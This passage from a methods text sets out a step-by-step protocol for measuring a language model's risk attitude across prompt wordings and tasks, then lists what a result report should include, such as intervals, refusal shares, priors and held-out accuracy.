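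Trained models are less useful for testing task effects. In another questionnaire, Wang and colleagues found that training on financial lotteries mainly changed the models' answers about financial risks and had smaller effects on questions about health, ethics and social life. A measurement that detects the trained attitude in finance but not in health may therefore be accurate.

### A measurement protocol

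An experimenter could combine these methods as follows:

1. Record the exact version of the language model, its system prompt, temperature and reasoning setting, and the tools it can use.
2. Decide whose attitude to measure and which decisions to predict. Collect tasks and wordings that resemble those decisions, including real user prompts where possible. Use at least sixteen wordings, vary several features at once, present every question in both option orders, and describe some outcomes as gains and others as losses.
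3. Set aside some wordings and at least one whole task. Write down the priors, the choice rule and the rule for invalid answers before collecting any data.
4. Run the planned analysis on simulated choosers, including some that break its assumptions, and change the design if the intervals contain the true values too rarely.
5. Collect a few draws of each question in fresh sessions. Where the language model switches all at once, add sure amounts inside the gap instead of more repeats, and record every refusal.
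6. Fit the hierarchical model under at least two theories of choice, such as a power curve and probability weighting.
7. Predict the answers that were set aside and look for clusters that suggest separate decision rules.
8. If the weights are available, train a copy to a known attitude and measure it in every wording.
9. Repeat the measurement after each change to the language model or its system prompt.

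A report of the result should give the overall level, the spreads between wordings and between tasks, and the ranges predicted for a new wording and a new task. With the worked example's figures and sixteen wordings, the overall level would be 9.1 tokens (95% interval about 8.6 to 9.6), and the range for a new wording would be about 7.0 to 11.2. A reader who saw only the narrower interval could conclude that the system is mildly risk-averse, even though some wordings would make it risk-seeking.

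The report should also state whose money or tokens were at stake, the range of payoffs and odds, the number of wordings, tasks and draws, and the share of refusals for each wording. It should include the priors, the results under other reasonable priors, the accuracy on the held-out wordings and tasks, and the full prompts. If the predictions for held-out wordings fail, the experimenter should publish the certainty equivalents for each wording instead of the combined posterior.
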